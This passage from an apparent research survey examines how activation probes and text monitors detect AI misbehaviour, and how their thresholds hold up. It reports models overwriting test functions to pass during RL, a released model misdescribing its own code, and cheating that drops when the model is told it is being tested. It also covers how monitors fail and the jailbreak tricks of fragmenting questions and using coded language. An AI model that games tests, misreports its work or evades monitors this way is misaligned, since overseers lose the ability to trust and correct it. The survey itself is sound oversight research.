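Cheating can also arise during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes an environment where Qwen3-4B could pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. The model learned to do this in every run, within about 100 training steps, although nobody had suggested it or trained the model on examples of it. It then cheated 79% of the time. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, told models about flaws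 in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. Such experiments are useful because the behaviour comes from the kind of pressure that developers apply in ordinary training, yet the researchers know the loophole and can check each run for it. However, the experiments cover only loopholes that somebody has thought of.

Cheating by released models is the most realistic evidence and the hardest to label. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post describing a couple of days' work, peralice (2026) at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because of how Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions. On closer inspection, the model had misdescribed its own code. Whether a model cheats spontaneously can also depend on whether it is told about the test. In one environment designed to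 tempt it, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. A developer who collects examples from obvious tests may therefore get few cases of cheating from newer models, and these may not be typical of what the models do in use.

The most informative design is to train a probe on artificial cases and test it on spontaneous ones, as Goodfire did with its synthetic code. Results from artificial cases alone can even lead researchers to choose the wrong probe. Jiang and colleagues chose their MultiMax probe because it did best in cross-validation on their own prompted runs. In a second coding environment, also built to elicit cheating, the MultiMax probe's AUROC fell to 0.634, while the attention probe they had not chosen reached 0.917.

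## Experiments on what the detectors respond to

A probe that detects cheating in one coding environment but fails in another has probably learned something about the first environment rather than about cheating. A good score on a labelled test can't rule this out. The probe may respond to the model's own processing, such as a decision to cheat, or only to clues in the text that any reader could use. A probe that depends on such clues will miss misbehavior that leaves none.

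Results so far are mixed on whether detectors respond to more than the text. Probes distinguished the denials of two models whose transcripts contained nothing a text monitor could use, so they must have responded to something outside the text. But for prompt injections, a classifier given only text lengths and positions scored at least 0.91. More direct experiments test whether removing a clue lowers the score, or keep the text the same and change the model's computation.

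### Keeping the sentence and removing the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify nearly all of the rewritten requests as harmless. The probes had classified at least 98.6% of the original requests correctly, but they classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as harmless.

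When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change their sentence structure, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes were therefore responding largely to the form of the request. They also responded to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original test, mostly scoring above 95%.

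The training data probably explain much of this. The harmful examples came from benchmarks of harmful requests and the harmless ones from general collections of instructions, so the probe could learn to predict the labels from sentence form alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm. A developer can make form less predictive by training on harmless questions that resemble attacks, as Kramár and colleagues did.

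Asking the model a question can also improve detection for reasons unrelated to the question's content. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes probes that read the activations after a short instruction to classify the input. As a control, the paper tested an instruction that named no criterion and just asked the model to choose between A and B. This still made malicious inputs easier to rank above harmless ones, so the model's judgment of malice doesn't explain the whole improvement. Naming the real criterion improved detection further when few false alarms were allowed.

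### Removing the rule

Some companies use detectors to check a model's output against written rules, such as those in the EU's data protection law, so a detector's verdict should depend on the rule. For example, keeping personal data for 400 days breaks a rule that requires deletion within 90 days but not one that allows two years.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested this with cases from 20 areas of regulation. Each case has a rule and a scenario. Their probe is the difference between a model's average activations on compliant and violating texts. They removed the part of each case that stated the outcome, such as a fine, then refitted the probe with different parts of the remaining text missing. The table gives the average AUROC for the probe, applied to a small Llama model's activations, and for a classifier that only counts words.

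| Text available | Probe | Word counter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Rule only | 0.563 | 0.588 |

The probe also scored about 0.955 when the words of the rule were shuffled or the rule was replaced with one from another area of law. The answer seems to be predictable from how bad the scenario sounds. A direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews, with no examples of compliance, averaged 0.914 on the same cases.

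Deleting the rule shows that the probe can do without it, but doesn't show whether the probe can use it. If the scenario alone reveals the label, even an ideal detector would do almost as well without the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built 200 groups of four cases, in which each of two rules appears with each of two scenarios and the labels reverse when the rule changes. For example, a group could combine the rules "delete within 90 days" and "keep for at least 90 days" with data kept for 30 days and data kept for 400 days. Neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label by itself, and a classifier that only counts words scores exactly 0.5.

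| Detector | AUROC on the crossed cases |
|---|---|
| Original probe, three models | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 |
| Two general safety classifiers | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, a classifier that receives the rule | 0.535 |
| Language model answering with one word | 0.507 |
| Same language model reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

The last result comes from only 40 of the 200 groups, but it shows that the cases can be solved from the text. Text monitors that answer immediately do as badly as probes on these cases, so the problem isn't specific to activations. In another test, Latent Policy Guard identified the applicable clause in 91% to 95% of cases. Yet when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one permitting the behaviour, the verdict changed only 7.1% of the time.

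The probes read the activations of models with at most 8 billion parameters, which processed each case in a single pass. A model that size may never compute whether 400 is more than 90, and then its activations contain no answer for a probe to detect. A larger model might compute the answer in one pass, and a model that reasoned through the case in writing first might have the conclusion in its later activations.

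### Replaying the exchange in a different context

Oldfield and colleagues tested the question from the other direction. They kept the text the same, or nearly the same, and changed the computation. Their main experiment uses posts from an online forum whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong:

1. A model reads a post and answers A (in the wrong) or B (not in the wrong), without writing out any reasoning.
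2. The same model answers again, this time with a hint from the user, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. A case is positive if the model had answered differently without the hint, and negative if it had given the same answer anyway.
4. A monitor reads the run with the hint and predicts whether the case is positive.

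The text shows the hint and the answer but not what the model would have said without the hint, so the model's own processing could plausibly help with this task. The monitor is an adapter that the researchers switch on after the model has answered, and it then answers the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" Unlike a probe on one layer, it can draw on everything the model has stored about the exchange.

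Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original runs and three others on altered replays through the same model. In the first type of replay, a different language model paraphrased the post. The second kept every word but put the whole exchange into a single user message. The third repeated the exchange exactly, after a system prompt that described it as a replay. All four monitors had to predict what happened in the original run.

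The researchers also tested two methods that need no training. The first is to ask the model the same question without the adapter. The second uses the *answer margin*, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in the original run. If the model gave the hinted answer only a slightly higher probability, it would probably have chosen the other answer without the hint. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over five training runs.

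| Source of the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Monitor on the original run | 0.97 |
| Monitor on the exchange in a single message | 0.96 |
| Monitor on the exact replay with a system prompt | 0.95 |
| Monitor on the paraphrased exchange | 0.90 |
| Answer margin | 0.96 |
| Asking the model, without training | 0.65 |

Before rounding, the monitor on the original run scored 0.014 higher than the best replay, the largest gap among the four models. On Gemma-4-12B, the gap was only 0.004, and its confidence interval included zero. Most of the signal therefore remains when the format changes.

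The small lead may be because the adapter can't read hidden states well. To check this, the researchers added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations at the answer token, two-thirds of the way through the network, and reversed its sign at random. The sign left no trace in the text, but an adapter trained to report it succeeded. The method can therefore read information found only in the activations, though a strong artificial signal may be much easier to read than a natural one.

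A text monitor could still do much worse, despite the small lead. Every replay went through the same model, so every monitor had access to activations shaped by the weights that determine how that model reacts to hints. A different language model reading the transcript would lack this advantage, and Oldfield and colleagues didn't train one for comparison. Their result shows that the exact context matters little, but they didn't test how much the model's own weights matter.

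Even the monitor on the original run used reconstructed activations, which the researchers produced by feeding the recorded tokens back through the model. In a check, this worked almost exactly as well as reading activations from the live run, as the information ceiling implies.

The lead was often larger on the 13% to 17% of test cases where paraphrasing the post changed the model's answer when there was no hint, and so changed whether the hint had made a difference. All the methods did worse on these cases, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. One plausible reason for the larger lead is that the model was close to switching between the two answers, so small details of the original computation decided the outcome. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

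The pattern was similar for an agent that decides whether to accept a proposed code change. The agent's tool returned the code with an injected note claiming that a human had already approved it, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the code without the note. On Qwen3-14B, the monitor on the original run scored 0.94 and the best replay 0.93. The answer margin, which had worked on the forum posts, scored only 0.56. On Gemma-4-12B, however, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, on less than half as much data. Larger models either accepted nearly every change or rejected nearly every change, which left too few cases of the other decision to test.

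### What activations add to a text monitor

In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed a measure of how much activations add to a text monitor, which Denamganaï describes as the *black-to-white boost*:

boost = performance with text and probe scores − performance with text alone

"Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts" measures how much better a "white-box" monitor, which uses the model's internals as well as text, performs than a "black-box" monitor, which uses only text. Deception probes gave only a weak boost, and they made monitoring worse on the one dataset where the visible text settles whether a statement is true. Extra information can hurt a real monitor that gives too much weight to an unreliable score.

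Gao measured the same kind of gain with classifiers that combined text and activations. The next table gives detection rates at thresholds chosen to keep false alarms below 5%.

| What the monitor predicts | Text alone | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | 5.3% | 2.6% |

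The first gain is large, but the text monitor was weak because it used only the words of the input. On the refusal task, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, so the gain of about 11 percentage points is more impressive. The gain was still 8 points on requests absent from the training data. Activations have a natural advantage on this task, though, because different models refuse different requests, and the forecasts came from a different model.

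On the injection task, the two rates are two detections and one detection out of 38, so we can conclude little from the difference. In a fourth task, predicting whether a web-browsing agent would fail, activations raised AUROC by 0.02, and the confidence interval included zero. Gao's results therefore support a gain on the two tasks about single inputs but not on the two about agents.

The high-stakes task also shows why a small gain in AUROC can matter. Adding activations raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, a little more than the lead in the replay experiment, but raised the detection rate by 26 points. This gain depends heavily on the threshold. When Gao allowed up to 10% false alarms, it fell to 8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

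The better a text monitor is, the less probes on a model's activations can add to it. In a retrospective on a competition to detect deceptive models, the research group EleutherAI reports that text monitoring worked much better than expected. A small language model was good at judging most forms of deception, even when the deceptive model was much larger, partly because it could use its own knowledge to estimate what the other model knew. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario but picked up irrelevant signals outside their training data.

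### Descriptions that fit more than one account

Decoders, which put activations into words, need a different test because a fluent description can be wrong in ways a reader won't notice. Denamganaï tested natural language autoencoders, the type of decoder in the earlier rabbit example, to see whether their descriptions let a reader tell a true account of a conversation from a nearly identical false one.

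A language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects of 96 real chatbot conversations, such as the topic or what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A second language model read the autoencoder's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation and judged which account the description supported.

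The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting as half. Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge a description from an unrelated conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right description covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

| What the judge read about Qwen2.5-7B | Score | Floor | Gain |
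|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the activation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| The conversation itself | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

Descriptions from the decoder for a second model, Gemma-3-12B, gave a gain of about 25%. The descriptions did contain real information, since the judge's score for Qwen rose to 0.857 when the false accounts came from other conversations instead of edits. A reader could usually tell which conversation a description was about, but not which details were true.

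The gap is partly due to the design. Each description covers one activation, while the judge of the conversation had the whole text. Denamganaï also kept only rivals that another language model had rejected after reading the conversation, so the text's nearly perfect score is unsurprising. Even so, a small model built only to check whether one text implies another gained 63% from the conversation, so most of the differences were not subtle.

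The way developers train these decoders may contribute to the problem. Training rewards a description if a partner model can rebuild the activation from it, and Denamganaï proves that no such score can guarantee that people will understand the description correctly. Suppose the describing model always swapped the words "copyright" and "trademark", and the partner swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the description would mislead every reader. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that started a decoder on implausible descriptions. After training, its reconstructions explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal decoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal decoder's.

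The conversation in this test contains enough information to determine the truth, so a decoder could at best match a good reader of the text. A second test therefore used multiple-choice questions with hints, where the transcript isn't enough to determine whether the hint caused the answer. Denamganaï compared cases where the model switched to the hinted option with cases where the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway.

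A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 on Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 on Gemma, depending on the set of questions, so the activations contained information that distinguished the groups. But none of the decoder's 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read the descriptions gained more than 8%.

The probe could have scored well just by detecting whether a hint pointed to the correct answer. Hints that changed Qwen's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints usually pointed to the correct one. On one question set, a detector that knew the correct answers and nothing about the model would score 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also tested the probe on only the questions from that set that Qwen got wrong without a hint. This shortcut doesn't work on those questions, but the probe still scored 0.84, though with a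 wide confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.96. This is fairly good evidence that the probe read something about how the model reached its answer.

The comparison also favours the probe because it had labelled examples and Denamganaï chose the token position where it worked best. The decoder had to describe the activation without any indication that hints mattered. An Activation Oracle, which can answer questions about activations, did no better on the hint test, but its only prompt was "Describe this text." Asking it directly about the hint would be a fairer test of how an operator would use it.

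### When text clues are enough

A detector that responds only to clues in the text can still be useful because it takes little compute. When Gao recorded one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model, a single request had no measurable delay and a batch of eight slowed by 0.067%.

Gao points out that a probe that takes little compute can be useful in a cascade even if it doesn't improve the text monitor's predictions. What a probe responds to therefore matters less for screening ordinary misuse than for detecting a model that hides its intentions.

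A word counter takes even less compute than a probe, so a developer should test one before choosing a probe. Sadhu and colleagues tested both on eleven sources of text, leaving each out of training in turn, and both had an average AUROC of 0.728. Their scores differed widely on some sources, however. On the regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and the word counter 0.523, while on questions about legal ethics, the probe scored 0.549 and the word counter 0.865.

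Sadhu and colleagues' probe also needs only about ten labelled pairs from each source, and a developer can refit it the same way after fine-tuning the model. When the researchers used it to choose among several candidate answers to the same instruction, the chosen answers passed an automatic check 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones. The gain disappeared when an attacker who knew the probe's direction added text designed to raise the score. Such a probe is therefore reasonable for sorting answers when nobody is trying to manipulate its scores. It is not suitable for enforcing a rule that may change, because its results would be almost the same under the new rule as under the old one.

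## From scores to alarms: false alarms and thresholds

A probe used to sort answers needs only to rank them well, which AUROC measures. An alarm also needs a threshold, and a person or a second system has to handle every case that exceeds it. The number of these cases depends mostly on how rare the harm is and how many checks the monitor makes, and AUROC reflects neither.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful exchanges. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.9% of the alarms are correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged exchanges to find one that is harmful.

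If the scores for harmful and harmless exchanges both follow bell curves of the same width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.995, which is excellent. But if the operator raised the threshold until half of the alarms were correct, the monitor would catch only about 36 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

One harmful exchange in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI compares detecting such messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

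A cascade can remove most of the false alarms by sending everything the probe flags to a second monitor. Suppose the second monitor keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. On average, 85.5 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the alarms are now correct.

This calculation assumes that the two stages' errors are independent, meaning that a harmless exchange the probe flags is no more likely than any other harmless exchange to be flagged by the second monitor. That is optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that the probe flags often look harmful. If the second monitor kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the alarms would be correct.

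### False alarms over a whole task

A monitor that scores every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm. Let p be the false positive rate per step. A harmless step raises no alarm with probability 1 − p, so if the errors are independent, n harmless steps all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this gives 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

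Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Gao points out that without independence, the false alarm rate per task can be anything from p to np, where p is the rate per step and n is the number of steps. For ten steps at 5%, the rate per task would be 5% if every task with a false alarm had one at all ten steps, and 50% if no task ever had more than one. An operator who only counts false alarms per step can't tell where in this range the monitor falls, however many steps the test includes.

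One response is to make the threshold stricter. Keeping false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step if errors were independent. But a strict threshold can eliminate most of the detections, as it did for the AgentDecept probe. A better method is to record the highest score in each of many harmless tasks and set the threshold from those maximums, which already reflect how errors cluster within a task.

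### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, an operator scores some harmless cases and picks a value that few of them exceed. If the sample is small, chance strongly affects that value. For example, if the operator wants at most 5% false positives and picks a threshold that exactly 5 of 100 harmless cases exceed, the true false positive rate will be above 5% about 62% of the time.

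Gao therefore requires 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The true rate can then exceed 5% only if none of the sampled cases came from the top 5% of all harmless scores. Each independent case has a 95% chance of falling outside that top 5%, so all m cases do so with probability 0.95ᵐ. For this probability to be at most 5%,

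m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The two-stage system above has a combined rate of 0.01% when its errors are independent.

The cases have to be independent and come from the same kind of traffic that the monitor will process, so 59 steps from one conversation don't qualify. A valid sample of 59 limits only false alarms, and setting the threshold at the highest score among the harmless cases may leave very few detections. A larger sample allows a lower threshold for the same 5% limit. With 100 cases, the operator can use the second-highest score, and with 372 cases, the twelfth-highest.

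### An audit of four benchmarks

Gao used this method to set thresholds for the four prediction tasks from the previous section. The injected instructions come from AgentDojo, with an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. The failed tasks come from ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent works in customer-management software.

The table gives the results for probes that read only activations. "Harmless" cases are those in which the predicted event did not occur, such as requests that the model answers.

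| What the probe predicts | AUROC | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | Detected / false alarms at 5% limit | Detected / false alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.945 | 69 | 50.0% / 1.0% | 64.6% / 2.0% |
| Refusal | 0.934 | 372 | 71.9% / 1.8% | 77.8% / 8.7% |
| Injected instruction (last token) | 0.803 | 100 | 5.3% / 0% | 52.6% / 18.7% |
| Injected instruction (average of tokens) | 0.922 | 100 | 0% / 0% | 10.5% / 0% |
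| Failed task | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

On AgentDojo, the probe that averages over tokens had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once.

This is partly because the AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the alarms depend on groups of attempts. Gao had the agent attempt each task ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt exceeded the threshold, so the threshold had to be above the highest score in nearly every group of harmless attempts. The last-token probe's AUROC in the table compares whole cases and is only 0.803. The number of attempts also mattered for the text monitor, which detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case but only 2 of 38 with ten. A service that runs each task once could therefore get quite different results.

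The sample had only 38 unsafe cases. Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40, and so labels the result as having insufficient support. Two more cases would hardly have changed the conclusion, since detecting none of 38 is strong evidence that the true detection rate is below about 10%. A bigger limitation is that the test used one small model, one layer and one kind of attack. The probe that averages over tokens was also a secondary analysis.

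At the 10% setting, the last-token probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two distributions evidently differed, even though both sets came from the same benchmark. Pooled rates also hid differences between applications. At the 5% setting, every unsafe case that any monitor detected came from the simulated Slack.

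The low detection rates on the other benchmarks have different causes. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold for either limit, so Gao set none and did not count the absence of alarms as a false positive rate of zero. On the high-stakes inputs, the small calibration sample required a threshold so high that only 1% of harmless cases raised an alarm, well below the 5% limit. More calibration data might allow a lower threshold and more detections. The refusal probe had plenty of calibration data, and its main problem at the 5% limit was that the scores of refused and answered requests overlapped.

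Choosing a probe by AUROC can lead to a worse alarm. When Gao trained a refusal probe to do well at false positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, and raised fewer false alarms. This training method is not a reliable way to improve alarms, however. Gao had already seen the test results when trying it, and a similar attempt aimed at the 5% setting cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

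Gao argues that a good ranking alone doesn't establish that a monitor will produce usable alarms, not that activation monitors fail in general. Gao notes that these monitors substantially improved detection at low false positive rates on two of the four benchmarks.

### Estimating how common a harm is

An operator may also want to know how often a harm occurs, including the cases the monitor missed. The number of alarms is a poor estimate. In the example of a million exchanges, it is about 100 times too high. If the operator knows the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, however, the true share of harmful exchanges, π, follows from the share that raise an alarm, a:

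a = dπ + f(1 − π), so π = (a − f) / (d − f)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive this formula for medical tests, where d is called the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, there are 10,089 alarms in a million exchanges, so a is 1.0089%. With d = 90% and f = 1%, the formula gives π = 0.01%, or 100 per million, which is correct.

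This estimate is correct only because the assumed false positive rate is exactly right. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the operator assumes slightly different rates for the same 10,089 alarms.

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated harmful exchanges per million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00% | 100 |
| 80% | 1.00% | 113 |
| 90% | 0.99% | 212 |
| 90% | 1.01% | −12 |

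An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the false positive rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative, whereas an error of ten points in the detection rate hardly matters. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the formula often gives negative results and treats the two rates as known when researchers have only estimated them.

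Edwards and colleagues also give the variance of the estimate when the operator has measured d on m known harmful cases and f on r known harmless ones, and has monitored n exchanges:

Var = [a(1 − a)/n + d(1 − d)π²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − π)²/r] / (d − f)²

With a million monitored exchanges, 100 known harmful cases and 1,000 known harmless ones, the standard error in the example is about 3,500 per million, 35 times the rate the operator is trying to estimate. Nearly all of this error comes from the last term, the uncertainty in the false positive rate. With a million known harmless cases, the standard error would still be about 160 per million. Even if the operator knew the true and false positive rates exactly, it would be about 110 per million, so the operator could not reliably distinguish 100 harmful exchanges from none in a single month of a million exchanges.

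*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same correction for probes that read a model's internals. The variance is divided by (d − f)², so weak probes need far more data. In the example, a probe that detected 30% of harmful exchanges instead of 90% would need about nine times as many monitored exchanges for the same precision, even if both rates were known exactly.

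The same problem affected an early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 99.5%, with a plausible range of 98.8% to 99.8% for the specificity. With these figures, the formula gives a true rate of 1.2%, but varying only the specificity within its range gives anything from 0.4% to 1.6%. One reanalysis of the survey gave a range of 0% to 2.1%.

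An operator with enough reviewers can check the alarms directly instead of subtracting an uncertain number of false ones. If reviewers confirm 90 of the 10,089 alarms and the detection rate is 90%, the estimated number of real cases is 90 / 0.9 = 100. This calculation doesn't use the false positive rate, although that rate still determines how much the reviewers have to read.

This method depends on the detection rate, which can be very low without anyone noticing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge with a recall of about 0.2 that raised no alarms on one set of conversations. If a monitor detects 20% of harmful exchanges and never raises a false alarm, seeing no alarms over 100 exchanges is compatible with a true rate of harmful exchanges of up to about 15%.

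### Why a threshold stops working

All of these calculations use detection and false positive rates measured in the past, and those rates can change when the users change. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, with thresholds set for 5% false positives on a curated set of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, because real prompts tended to score higher than curated ones. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate closer to 5%, but the detectors then caught some families of attacks much less reliably than others.

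Updating the model can have the same effect even if the users stay the same. The probe and its threshold don't change, but the updated model produces different activations, so the scores change. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless cases exceed the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters to detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, then replaced the model with a later version and kept the old probe and threshold.

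The largest increase in the false positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B, which is trained only to continue text, with the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The detection rate rose from 40% to 79%, so an operator who looked only at detections would have thought the monitor had improved. At one middle layer, the share of prompts the probe flagged in a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 5% to 48%.

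Replacing Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 with v0.2 had the opposite effect. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value, and detection fell from 74% to 37%, though AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous because missed detections don't prompt complaints.

The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons that started from base models. Most of these updates trained a base model to follow instructions, which an operator of a finished chatbot would rarely do. In nine other comparisons, nearly all between versions or training stages of instruction-following models, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The later training stages of two model families changed the rate only slightly, to between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in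 the two groups, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

Safety training may push a probe's false positive rate especially far from its target. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on safety data, the rate was off by a factor of about 10 on average across layers, compared with about 1.6 after fine-tuning on general instruction data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once.

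Other updates damage the ranking too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two models and four monitoring tasks. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43% of cases, or 54% when combined with quantization. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones that resemble them were the most robust. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, but that quantization alone caused no comparable loss.

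Even so, checking AUROC is a poor way to detect that a threshold has stopped working. In Shire and Kim's first group of comparisons, taken layer by layer, a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. An alternative that needs no new labels is to keep the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, run them through the new model, and estimate the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. This method flagged 92% of the same cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others.

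The fix is equally simple if the detector still ranks prompts as it did before the update. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, and the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. The detection rate may not recover. For the Mistral-7B update with the largest increase, it was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

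If the ranking has worsened, the operator can try to map the new model's activations back to those of the old one. Duan did this without labels and repaired all 111 damaged probes in a targeted test. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. But when Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, one left the false positive rate off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 27 updates they tested, and the other did so in 13. So an operator who repairs a probe this way still has to measure the false positive rate again and, if necessary, reset the threshold.

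## Monitors in working systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run probes in working systems, and Goodfire sells them. Live traffic comes from real users and attackers and includes far more text than any test set, so these systems could provide the best evidence of what activation monitors do in practice. The public figures mostly cover costs, refusals and attacks by paid testers. A monitor's misses are much harder to identify from live traffic.

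### Anthropic's probe and second classifier

Cunningham and colleagues designed Constitutional Classifiers++ to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the system it replaced, one language model checked the user's prompt and another checked Claude's answer without seeing the prompt. Attackers exploited this split. Some broke a harmful question into fragments, for example by scattering them among the functions of a computer program, and had Claude put the question back together. Others had Claude answer in coded language, so that text about chemical reagents seemed to be about food flavorings.

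These tricks also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

They first replaced both checkers with a single language model that reads the whole exchange, which was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller language model in front of it to screen the traffic. In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe screens the traffic while Claude writes, and the second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

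| System | Compute, relative to the old system | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, two separate checkers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

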